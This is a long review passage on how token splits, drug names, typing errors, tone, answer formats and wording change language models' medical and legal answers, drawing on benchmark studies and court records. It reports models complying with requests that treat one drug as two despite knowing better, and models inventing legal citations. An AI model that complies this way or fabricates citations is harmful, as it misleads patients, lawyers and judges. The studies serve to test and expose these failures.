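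A model can perform well on unusual token splits and still represent them differently from the usual ones. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared OLMo-2 7B's internal states for the usual and unusual splits of programming questions at different points in its training. The differences shrank in most layers during training but never disappeared, and the average difference grew in the final layer. Typing errors, which change the text itself, produced a similar pattern.

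The remaining differences affect answers. When Jain and colleagues split the same question into tokens in several ways, the model sometimes solved a problem it had missed with the usual split, though unusual splits could also hurt its performance on easy problems. Their main measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. This measure suits programming, where a test can identify the working answer, but a patient who asks about a dose gets one reply and has no such test.

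### When the normal split is the bad one

Retokenisation gives a model splits that it would never see in ordinary use. Other researchers look for text that the tokeniser itself splits badly. In a language written without spaces, for example, a tokeniser may join the end of one word to the start of the next. Yang and colleagues cite *Tokenization Matters!* (2024), by Dixuan Wang and others, as evidence that such text can make models fail.

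The two findings are compatible. Single characters don't mislead a model about where a word begins, so it can combine them freely. But a bad split by the normal tokeniser can contain a familiar token with the wrong meaning, which the model then has to override. A model that handles single characters well may therefore still do poorly on misleading tokens.

An English example is affixal negation, in which a prefix or suffix negates a word, as in "uninteresting" or "effortless". *Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) studied how GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Flan-T5 handle it. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is useful because it measured how words were split into tokens separately from how the models answered.

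Truong and colleagues count "anticlinal", a geological term, as a negated word with the prefix "anti-". BERT's tokeniser splits it into "anti", "clin" and "al", which keeps the prefix whole, but GPT-4's splits it into "antic", "l" and "inal", which makes the prefix part of an unrelated word. GPT-4's tokeniser kept the affix as a separate token in about 67% of 2,089 negated words, and the best tokeniser did so in about 75%.

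The models did better than one might expect from those splits. With instructions and two examples, GPT-4 recognised 89.0% of the negated words and correctly classified 99.7% of the others. The researchers found no statistically significant correlation between correct splits and correct answers. When they added a hyphen, as in "un-intended", the tokenisers preserved more affixes and the models recognised more negations. But a hyphen also makes the prefix more conspicuous, so the improvement can't be attributed to better splits alone.

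Some words, such as "deserve" and "unidirectional", look negative but aren't. Truong and colleagues collected 330 words whose first or last token matched a negative affix by coincidence. Flan-T5 classified 95.8% of them correctly, and most of its errors were on words starting with "uni-" that its tokeniser had split after "un". Bad splits do seem to cause mistakes here, but only in a small group of words.

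The models also did not reliably infer meaning from affixes in invented words. When Truong and colleagues attached negative affixes to meaningless words, as in "dis-roagly", GPT-4 classified only 43.4% as negated. Most errors involved affixes whose meaning varies from word to word, such as re- and di-. Models often did infer meaning from the affixes in invented drug names, perhaps because drug affixes have more consistent meanings.

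### Do token splits explain reliance on drug endings?

Mo and colleagues tested this possibility. For each real drug, they compared the tokeniser's split with an ideal split into one token for the stem and one for the affix. They measured how far the boundaries between tokens differed from the ideal boundary, and they divided the actual number of tokens by the ideal number. If a tokeniser cut ampicillin into "am", "pi" and "cillin", for example, this ratio would be 3 / 2 = 1.5.

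They then checked whether either measure correlated with the affix score, which estimates how much of a model's response to a name comes from the name's ending alone. They found no significant correlation for OLMo, Qwen or Meditron3 in either the multiple-choice or the open-ended tasks, so these models' reliance on endings doesn't appear to be a simple by-product of how the tokeniser splits the name.

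A null result could also mean that the test was too weak, but it would probably have detected a strong effect. If Mo and colleagues used all 653 drugs and corrected for 12 comparisons, a correlation of about 0.11 would have been significant. If they left out the drugs with no reliable signal, the threshold for OLMo in multiple choice would be about 0.18. They don't report the correlations, so a weak link remains possible. The affix scores are also noisy, which makes a real link harder to detect. Meditron3 is a version of Qwen, so the six settings probably involve only two tokenisers.

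Word recovery may explain the null result. If the early layers reassemble a name from its pieces, the model may recognise -cillin even when the tokeniser has split it. Researchers could test this without a new tokeniser by splitting the same drug names at the affix boundary in one version and through the affix in another, then comparing the affix scores. This would control for differences between drugs, which a correlation across 653 names can't do.

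### Misspelled names, abbreviations and doses

Misspelling a drug name changes both its letters and how it is split into tokens. The experiments by Zheng and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and Jain and colleagues did not test drug names separately, so they can't show which change would matter more. A tester could investigate this by asking the same question about "ampicillin" with its usual tokens, "ampicillin" with the affix split into letters, and "ampicilin". Comparing the first two answers would measure the effect of the split, and comparing the last two would mostly measure the effect of the missing letter. The same test would help explain errors caused by typing mistakes in patients' messages.

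A hurried reader can confuse look-alike drug names such as hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. A tokeniser always gives different names different token sequences, because the tokens join back into the original text. A model might still confuse the drugs later, as OLMo apparently did with antazoline and naphazoline. But if a doctor types the wrong one of two real names, the spelling won't reveal the mistake. The model would have to check whether the drug fits the diagnosis and the dose. With sound-alike names, the error may occur in dictation, before the text reaches the tokeniser.

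Abbreviations are ambiguous regardless of how the tokeniser splits them. "MS" can stand for morphine sulfate, magnesium sulfate or multiple sclerosis, and the tokens are the same in each case, so only the surrounding text can show which is meant.

Tokenisation has a more plausible role in dose errors. If 1.0 mg loses its decimal point, it becomes 10 mg. Under the Llama rule, "1.0" is three tokens and "10" is one, so they share no tokens, whereas 125.0 and 1250 share all but one. If tokenisation matters, a model should confuse 125.0 with 1250 more often than 1.0 with 10. A tester could check by asking for the larger dose in many such pairs, then repeating the questions with every digit as a separate token. Any improvement would come from the change in tokenisation, because the doses and wording would be the same.

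## Experiments that reword medical questions

A rewording test asks a model the same question in a different form and checks whether the answer changes. Unlike splitting a text into different tokens, rewording it can change its meaning. Someone therefore has to judge whether the two versions mean the same thing before a changed answer can show that the model responded to form. The judgment is easy for "Advil" and "ibuprofen", which name the same painkiller. It is much harder for "I have chest pain" and "I think I maybe have some chest pain", because a doctor could reasonably ask the second patient different questions.

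### Why accuracy hides changed answers

Testers usually report how far accuracy falls, but a small fall can conceal many changed answers. Suppose a model answers 200 questions in both forms, with these results:

| | Reworded: right | Reworded: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original: right | 132 | 18 |
| Original: wrong | 6 | 44 |

Accuracy falls from 75% to 69%, but the verdict changes on 24 questions, or 12%. The fall in accuracy is smaller because 18 answers go from right to wrong while six go from wrong to right, offsetting six of the losses.

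An exact paired test ignores the 176 questions whose verdict stayed the same. If rewording made no systematic difference, each of the 24 changes would be equally likely to be from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would then occur about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02), so the fall in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. With a split of 12 to 12, the test would detect no change in accuracy, although the model would be just as unstable.

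Even the 12% can be too low, since the model may have given two different wrong answers to some of the 44 questions it missed twice. It can also overstate the effect of the wording, because many models answer with some randomness. Asking the original question twice shows how often an answer changes between right and wrong without any rewording.

### Brand names for generic names

Replacing a drug's generic name with a brand name is a nearly ideal rewording, because both names refer to the same medicine. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this to two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MedQA from the United States and MedMCQA from India, and called the result RABBITS.

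The researchers took 2,271 generic names and 6,961 linked brand names from RxNorm, a drug vocabulary kept by the US National Library of Medicine. Experts narrowed these to pairs of one generic and one brand name, and a program swapped the names in both questions and answers. Two physicians then reviewed the questions in several rounds and removed those where a swap had made the text inaccurate, ambiguous or illogical. This left 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. The original questions nearly always used generic names, so the published results cover only swaps from generic to brand.

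Most models did worse after the swap, with accuracy falling by 1 to 10%, and by 4% on average. Llama-3-70B, one of the more accurate open models, fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. The paper reports only net accuracy, so the share of questions that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right may have been larger.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that test questions leaked into the models' training data. A model that saw an exam question in training may associate the answer with the original wording, so changing a name in the question could make the answer harder to recall. They searched Dolma, an open collection of training text, for short sequences from the questions and found matches for 99% of the MedQA test set and 34% of the MedMCQA set.

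However, scores fell more on MedMCQA, the set with less leakage. The researchers explain this by suggesting that leakage protected the MedQA scores, which is plausible if a model can recognise a long patient case despite one changed name. If so, leakage may inflate scores on both versions and hide fragility rather than cause it. Their check on an early OLMo model, trained only on Dolma, is inconclusive. The model's MedQA score stayed at 31.2%, not far above guessing, so it had little room to fall. Its MedMCQA score fell by 3 points, or only about ten questions.

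Replacing a generic name with a brand name also removes the affix, because WHO's guidance is to keep affixes out of trade marks. A model that relied on the ending of the generic name would lose that cue. Brand names are also rarer in training text, as Gallifant and colleagues confirmed in four large collections. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but a further analysis could compare the drop in accuracy for drugs with reliable affixes to the drop for equally common drugs without them.

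Failure to recognize brand names could explain only part of Llama's 7-point drop. In a separate multiple-choice test, the larger models matched brand and generic names more than 97% of the time. The MedQA questions contained 816 replacements, or about two each, so a model that missed 3% of names would miss one in roughly 6% of questions. Even if all of those answers had changed from right to wrong, accuracy would have fallen by only about 6 points. The models seem to have been able to match a drug's two names without always using that ability when they answered a question about a patient.

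A later experiment found a wider gap between the facts models can recall and the facts they use. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, sent five models requests that treat two names for the same drug as different drugs, such as "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol". All five could match the names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama-3-8B with 47. When the prompt allowed refusal and told the models to recall how the names relate, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason.

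These models therefore had the knowledge but didn't apply it unprompted. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards helpfulness, which is a different fault from misreading a name. No one seems to have published a re-run of RABBITS on models from 2025 or 2026, so we can't infer from its figures how much a brand name would affect a current system.

### Typing errors, tone and gender in patients' messages

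Abinitha Gourabathina, who led several of the studies below, told MIT News that developers often train and test models on exam questions, but people then use the models for very different tasks. Patients, for example, make spelling mistakes and exaggerate or hedge. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested the advice that four models, including GPT-4, gave in response to messages altered in nine ways. The messages were health posts from Reddit and questions attached to summaries of cancer patients, which GPT-4 had written.

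The models had to decide whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they needed a resource such as a test or referral. The table gives the average change in advice, in percentage points, for seven of the rewordings.

| Change to the message | Self-care | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
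| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

All these changes were statistically significant except the effect of extra spaces on tests and referrals. Part of each figure may still be ordinary variation between runs.

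The advice tended to move towards less care. Colourful language raised the paper's measure of reduced care by 6.5 points on the self-care question, and swapping the patient's gender raised it by 5.2. Typing errors had no clear effect on that measure, but they changed the self-care advice about as often as extra spaces did, so they seem to have made the advice less stable without pushing it firmly in one direction. With extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

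For the visit advice, adding extra spaces produced a change of 0.9 points but a rise of 4.0 points in reduced care. These figures can't both be shares of all the answers, because reductions in care are only some of the changes. The size of the shift towards less care is therefore less certain than the finding that the advice changed.

### Which changes carry information?

Extra spaces give a doctor no information about an illness, and neither do typing errors that leave the symptom, drug and dose clear. A program inserted both by fixed rules, so they provide the cleanest evidence of sensitivity to form. They changed the self-care advice by 6 to 7 points.

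The gender changes and the uncertain and colourful versions are harder to interpret, because a language model wrote them and they can change what the patient reports. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) instructed the model to use words such as "possibly", "maybe" and "suppose" in the uncertain versions, and words such as "really" and "very" in the colourful ones. "I suppose I took the tablets" is weaker evidence than "I took the tablets", and a careful doctor would check whether the patient took them. Adding "really" or "very" can turn tiredness into severe tiredness.

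Gender can still be medically relevant after pregnancies, prostate cancer and other sex-specific conditions are removed. In one Reddit post printed in the 2025 study, a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters asks when she would need medicine to prevent a stroke. A widely used score for stroke risk in atrial fibrillation has long counted female sex as a risk factor, so a change in advice after swapping the gender in that post wouldn't necessarily be bias.

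Colourful language changed the self-care advice by 12.9 points, about twice as much as extra spaces. Some of the difference may be a reasonable response to what sounds like a worse symptom, rather than an effect of tone alone. A tester could separate the two by adding the emotional words only to sentences that report no symptoms, such as the greeting or the thanks.

Wording can also make an answer less complete without making it wrong. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 low-risk health questions, each phrased in many ways. Some versions used accurate medical terms and a clear structure, while others expressed the same need in less technical, less organised language. Answers to the latter left out more key facts and gave fewer concrete next steps, though two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample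 of 230 answers.

The effect is small but appeared in all five models. On a five-point scale of missing substance, scores for plainer questions in English were worse by 0.08 to 0.15, equivalent to between one answer in 12 and one in 7 dropping a full point. An ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the effect, because every answer the reviewers checked was factually correct. Part of the difference may be legitimate adaptation, since the technical versions also gave clearer context and someone who asks a simple question may want a short answer. But the scoring was designed to accept simple wording and penalise only missing substance, such as advice on when to seek help.

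### Do doctors change their advice too?

A change in a model's advice is less troubling if doctors also change theirs in response to the same rewordings. MedPerturb compared four models with 36 medical students, whom it calls clinicians, on 800 texts. The students recommended self-care more often than the models, by about 37 percentage points on average. The models almost never recommended self-care and almost always recommended a test or referral.

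MedPerturb concludes that changes of gender and tone influence models more than people. It bases this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the altered one. Mutual information is a poor measure of stability here because it also depends on how varied the answers are. A model that recommends self-care in 2% of cases and never changes an answer scores only 0.14 bits. A person who recommends it in 40% of cases and changes one answer in five scores about 0.26, which would count as more stable. MedPerturb's comparison therefore can't show that the models were less stable than the students, at least for self-care.

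When GPT-4 turned a case into a simulated conversation and then summarised it, the students recommended self-care over 30% more often and asked for about 20% fewer tests and referrals, while the models' average advice hardly changed. The summary may have left out or played down symptoms, so the students may have been responding to content rather than style.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using ten qualified physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. The majority view of three physicians served as the right answer for each original case, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. GPT-4o agreed with the majority 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the physicians. But its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points on the colourful version.

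The other models varied widely. Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9 points of accuracy under colourful language, and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 under every kind of rewording. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the original cases but never lost more than 3.6 points. Choosing a model by its accuracy on the original cases would therefore favour a less stable model over a more stable one.

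To deal with the problem of meaning, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice was the same for both versions. These are the average changes across four rewordings, in percentage points:

| Rater | Overall | Test or referral | Visit | Self-care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −3.7 |
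| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.5 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.6 | −6.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −15.6 | −16.3 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −19.5 | −12.5 | −0.7 |

The physicians' stability in this table is expected because the researchers kept only cases where the majority of physicians had not changed its advice. The models' losses are more informative, since they show that a rewording can change a model's advice without changing that of most physicians. But Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that the same yes-or-no answer from physicians doesn't prove that two texts are clinically equivalent. A physician might recommend a visit in both cases but treat one as more urgent.

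The direction of the error was also the opposite of that in the 2025 study. The models in the 2026 benchmark recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording often increased this tendency. The two studies tested different models and used different programs to alter the messages, so we can't tell what caused the reversal. We also can't assume that a typing error or an emotional tone will always push a model towards neglect, or always towards caution. The benchmark's models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect in newer systems is unknown.

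### Changing the answer options

Experiments can also change the answer options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked whether the new option was correct, 68 questions remained. In one example, the correct answer had been "Reassurance", so the model now had to reject every treatment listed.

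All six models did worse. The two reasoning models fell least, DeepSeek-R1 from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, although the paper's text and table are inconsistent about how much each one lost.

Whether a fall in accuracy is statistically significant depends on how many answers changed in each direction. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest fall, a net loss of six questions, which Bedi and colleagues report as significant. On an exact paired test, a net loss of six is significant only if six questions went from right to wrong and none went the other way (p ≈ 0.03). With seven losses and one gain, the net loss would be the same but p would be about 0.07.

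The new option, "none of the other answers", changes the reasoning that a question requires, so a falling score doesn't prove pattern matching. Bedi and colleagues argue that it does, because the clinical reasoning stays the same. A model can answer the original question by picking the best of four options, even if it isn't sure that the option is right. To choose the new option, it has to decide that each of the other three is actually wrong, so a merely acceptable treatment can mislead it. Students would probably find this harder too, but the study didn't test any. A model may also have a low prior for "none of the other answers" if exam writers mostly use that phrase as a wrong option.

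The drops in score are still good evidence that high scores depend partly on recognising a familiar answer. They don't show that models rely on surface wording, because the test leaves the spelling and phrasing of the drug names and symptoms in the question unchanged and replaces an option with one that has a different meaning. A model could fail this test even if affixes, typing errors and tone had no effect on its answers.

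Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, put the same change beside milder ones. Their seven versions of each question included the standard form, one without option letters, one with Roman numerals, one with the right answer always in position D, and one with no options at all. Another asked for the three wrong answers, and the last replaced the right answer with "None of the provided options". They then counted how often a model got all seven right:

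| Model | Average accuracy | Right on all seven versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1% | 3.3% |

GPT-5-mini's two scores differ by 26 points, mostly because of one version. The model scored 64.1% on the version with "None of the provided options" and between 80.8% and 90.6% on the other six. A question counts toward the strict score only if the model answers all seven versions correctly, so that score could not exceed 64.1%. The other six versions lowered it by only another 6 points. Truly superficial changes, such as Roman numerals, therefore lowered this model's score much less than the 26-point gap suggests.

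Medical training didn't reliably help. Llama3-Med42-8B got 12.9% of questions right on all seven versions, compared with 8.9% for its general model, but MedGemma-4B and MediPhi-3.8B got fewer right than the general models they came from. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the reasoning models' inconsistency may be random.

They then hid the questions and showed GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash only the options. The models typically scored 40 to 50%, when guessing would give 25%. As with the imaginary organ Glianorex, part of an exam score can come from the options themselves. The models might be using an option's length or style, or medical knowledge about which of four treatments examiners usually ask about. Their answers were also very unstable when the format changed, and they got at most about 10% of items right across all versions.

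### Audits of medical advice and the missing incident reports

Doctors, relatives and patients describe the same illness differently, so a system in use must handle that variation too. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 19 mental health cases in three voices, as a clinician's terse medical notes, a caregiver's plain English, and a patient's casual, misspelled writing. They collected 35,055 free-text answers from 41 models, including several released in 2026.

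For binge-eating disorder, the researchers measured how often answers mentioned lisdexamfetamine, the only medicine with US approval for that condition. When they asked for general recommendations, the drug came up in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to caregivers and 18% of answers to patients. When they asked specifically about medication, the figures were 91%, 83% and 79%. So most models could connect the drug with the patient's description, but they seldom mentioned it unless the patient asked about medication.

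This difference may be sensible, because medicines need a prescription and a model might reasonably send a patient to a professional first. The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. The audit also doesn't show that writing style caused the difference, because the speaker's role changed at the same time and the clinician's version named the diagnosis. Separating the effects of style and role would require testing a misspelled note from a clinician and a polished one from a patient.

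Flathers and colleagues accessed the models through programming interfaces for developers, with no added instructions, so a consumer app built on the same model could behave differently. Other evaluations of public models don't test wording. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study from Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, that gave 21 models 29 standardized cases. According to Technology Networks, all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information, but did poorly at listing possible diagnoses earlier. Standardized cases can reveal weak reasoning, but they can't show whether a patient's own wording would have changed the answer.

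None of these studies traces an injury to a surface cue, and none followed patients after they received advice. The lack of reported injuries is weak evidence that no one has been hurt, because this kind of harm would be very hard to detect. A patient whom a chatbot tells to stay at home sees only the answer to the message she sent, so she can't know that the chatbot might have told her to see a doctor if she had made no typing errors. If she gets worse, her doctor will probably blame the illness or the delay, and the conversation may never enter her medical record. Harm from something the answer left out is even harder to detect, because a patient can't report that the chatbot failed to mention a treatment she has never heard of.

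An investigator would need her exact message, the model version and its settings, and would then have to run the original and a corrected copy many times. Even a clear result would give only a rate. If the model advised staying at home in 30% of runs on her message and 20% of runs on the corrected copy, the typing errors would account for about a third of the stay-at-home advice on the original message, but the investigator couldn't tell whether they caused the advice she received. An incident report that records only the final advice and the injury wouldn't contain enough information to make even this estimate.

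## Evidence from law: case names, wording and dialect

A language model can produce what looks like a citation to a case that does not exist. It can also change its answer to a legal question when only the wording of the question has changed.

US citations follow a rigid format. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites one appeal decision as "United States v. Farris, 171 F.4th 920 (6th Cir. 2026)". Here 171 is the volume, "F.4th" is the series that publishes federal appeal decisions, and 920 is the decision's first page. Every such citation in the training text helps a model learn that "F.4th" follows a volume number and goes with an appeals court. But it can learn that Farris begins on page 920 only from text that cites Farris. A citation that gave the page as 860 would look just as correct.

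Changes of wording are harder to judge in law than in most fields, because a single word can decide a case. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) list changes that should alter a verdict, such as turning an intentional act into a negligent one, and changes that should not, such as putting the same facts in a different order. Sorting changes into these two groups requires knowledge of the law.

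### Famous cases and obscure ones

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on 5,000 real cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts (the district courts, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court). Some questions needed only basic facts, such as which court decided the case, while others asked for a quotation or for the relation between two cases. On the questions with a checkable answer, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These models are now old, so the pattern of errors is more useful than the rates.

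All four models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. The form of the citation may explain part of this. When the researchers asked which court decided a case, they supplied its citation, and the series abbreviated "U.S." contains only Supreme Court decisions. A model could therefore identify the court in every Supreme Court case from the abbreviation alone. The abbreviation for appeals decisions leaves 13 possible courts, and the one for district court decisions leaves 94.

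Comparing Supreme Court cases with each other avoids this problem, because their citations all have the same form. Dahl and colleagues ranked the cases by how central they are in the citation network. The models made fewer errors on more central cases, and for three of the four models, errors fell sharply above the 90th percentile. The models made the fewest errors on decisions from 1953 to 1969 and the most on the oldest and newest decisions.

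These results fit the idea that models learn most about the cases people write about most, but the researchers didn't count how often each case appears in training text. The idea also doesn't easily explain why, among the courts of appeals, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential.

The models' wrong answers often had the same form as correct ones. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, each model named a few justices far too often. Llama 2 favoured Justice Story and PaLM 2 favoured Justice McLean. BianCang showed a similar pattern when it kept adding liquorice to Chinese medicines. Because the justices are real, a reader can't tell from the name that the answer is a guess.

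A model can score well on some of the tests by giving the same answer every time. The main test of whether a case exists used only real cases, so a model that always answered "yes" would get full marks, and the models tended to answer "yes" whatever the case. Llama 2 did very well on questions with a false premise, such as a request for details of a dissent that a judge never wrote, but it often rejected the premise by denying that the real case or judge existed. When asked whether one case agreed with another, the models were wrong about half the time. A model that always answered "agree" would have been wrong only 43% of the time, because 2,839 of the 5,000 pairs did agree.

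### Real citations that may do no work

Many legal research tools now use retrieval, fetching passages from a database and giving them to the model with the question. The model can then copy a citation instead of reconstructing it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and others that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Those rates aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 58%, because the two studies used different questions. But they show that access to real cases doesn't eliminate hallucination, since a tool can still cite a real case for a claim the case doesn't support.

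Even an accurate citation may not influence the answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tests for this by swapping the legal authority in a problem and checking whether the model's verdict changes. On one of its four datasets, the verdict changed in only 43.3% to 50.0% of cases, depending on the model. The models engaged with the authority in their reasoning in 70% to 100% of cases, but returned to it after committing to an answer in 3.3% to 83.3%.

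A model can be correct to give the same verdict after one authority is swapped for another, because both may support the same result. The best evidence therefore comes from problems where the swap changes the correct answer, and three of the datasets allow that check.

Training for legal reasoning did not clearly help. On US Supreme Court cases, Legal-Δ-14B, a legal reasoning model, scored 70.0% for dependence on authority, while a general model with 70 billion parameters scored 76.7%. Each model was tested on 30 cases, so the difference is two cases.

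These models can mention an authority without relying on it, whereas in the drug experiments models relied on an affix without mentioning it.

### Fabricated citations in court records

Court records show that invented citations reach judges. The lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Its entry for Mata v. Avianca, decided in New York in June 2023, lists ten fabricated cases from a lawyer who had used ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's worldwide total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company, reports that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, with 1,492 in the United States.

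The total therefore tripled in less than ten months. More lawyers may be using models, and more judges may be checking citations and writing about the fakes they find, so the increase doesn't show that models became three times as likely to invent cases. Nobody knows how many filings relied on a model and contained no errors, so the records can't provide an error rate.

The records are also incomplete. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, which reposts an early description of the database, says it covers only court decisions, so it leaves out other fake citations. A fake enters the database only if someone notices it and a court then writes about it. An invented case with a strange name is easier to catch than a real case cited for the wrong point, so the database probably overrepresents such inventions. However, according to Pfefferkorn, who studies technology policy at Stanford, Charlotin's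 categories cover false quotations, misrepresented cases and overruled cases as well as fabrications.

Models may invent cases because they imitate the form of a citation. That explanation is plausible, but these court records can't confirm it. In a May 2026 entry from a federal court in California, Charlotin lists one fabricated case and a fine of $1,000, and gives the AI tool only as "Implied". No one can rerun the request without the tool, the model version and the prompt. The model might have combined two real cases or copied an error from a web page, or a lawyer might have garbled a genuine citation while editing.

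Researchers could examine the fake citations for signs of imitation. If models imitate form, the fakes should usually pair the right reporter series with the right court and have a volume number that fits the year, but the volume and page together should point to a different opinion. Mistakes in copying genuine citations should instead leave most of the original details intact. This test would help identify imitation across many citations, but it couldn't settle the cause of any single one.

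### Statutes made of invented words

Questions about known cases test memory, but a lawyer also has to apply rules to facts. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme separated memory from rule application in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023). GPT-3 did better than earlier systems on questions about US tax law. The researchers also wrote simple statutes with invented terms, which GPT-3 could not have seen in training, and asked straightforward questions about them. GPT-3 did poorly on these, even though the prompt contained the whole rule.

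A model can answer a question about a made-up statute from the text alone, unlike a question about an invented drug's effects. GPT-3's failure suggests that familiar legal vocabulary helped it with real tax law. But strange words can also make a rule harder to follow. A test that separated these explanations would give the same rule once in ordinary terms and once in invented ones.

GPT-3's score may not hold for newer models. In the 2026 experiments with fictional languages, some of them could follow rules about forms that they had never seen, at least on the easier tasks.

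### Different answers to an identical question

A model can change its answer to a legal question even when the wording stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 federal appeal cases in which one judge dissented. They used a model to summarise the facts and the best arguments for each side, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case. They put each question to three models 20 times, using settings meant to make the output as predictable as possible. A question counted as unstable if even one of the 20 answers favoured a different party.

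| Model | Unstable questions | Answers that matched the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude was much more stable than GPT-4o but no more accurate, so stability does not indicate that an answer is right. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received (28%).

Requiring all 20 answers to match is a strict criterion. If a model gives the less common answer 5% of the time, that answer has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of appearing at least once in 20 attempts. Two answers from the same model would differ only 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time, so a rewording test could show about that much change by chance.

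*Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that a model's legal answers depend on the distribution of words instead of legal knowledge, and that identical questions should produce identical answers. The instability found a year later only weakly supports that view, because a legal expert who compared pairs of opposing answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in the weight given to each argument, as the judges had differed in the original cases. *Caveat Lector* also accepts that some legal questions have more than one defensible answer.

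### Is a trampoline landscaping?

US judges often interpret a legal text by asking how an ordinary speaker would understand it. In 2024, federal judge Kevin Newsom consulted language models on such questions in two opinions. One concerned whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that models are trained on so much text, from dissertations to gossip, that they can predict how people ordinarily use words.

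Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that reasoning on 138 insurance scenarios. They gave 15 models nine forms of each question, mostly small variations that keep the facts and the legal issue the same. Seven of the nine ask for "yes" or "no":

| Form of the question | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Covered |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Covered |
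| Is John not covered? | Not covered |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Covered |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | Not covered |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | Not covered |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Covered |

The other two offer options A and B, once in each order. A model that always answered "yes" and always chose A would therefore find John covered in five forms and not covered in four, regardless of his policy's terms. The smallest Llama model with instruction training split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios, as it would if it answered this way.

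Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same judgment in all nine forms, about as many as coin tosses would (2,070 × 2/2⁹ ≈ 8). But the models weren't answering at random. A fixed preference for "yes" also makes unanimity impossible, and the researchers acknowledge that "disagree" combined with "not" is confusing even for people. When they left out the four most troublesome forms, the judgments were unanimous 33% of the time, compared with about 6% for coin tosses.

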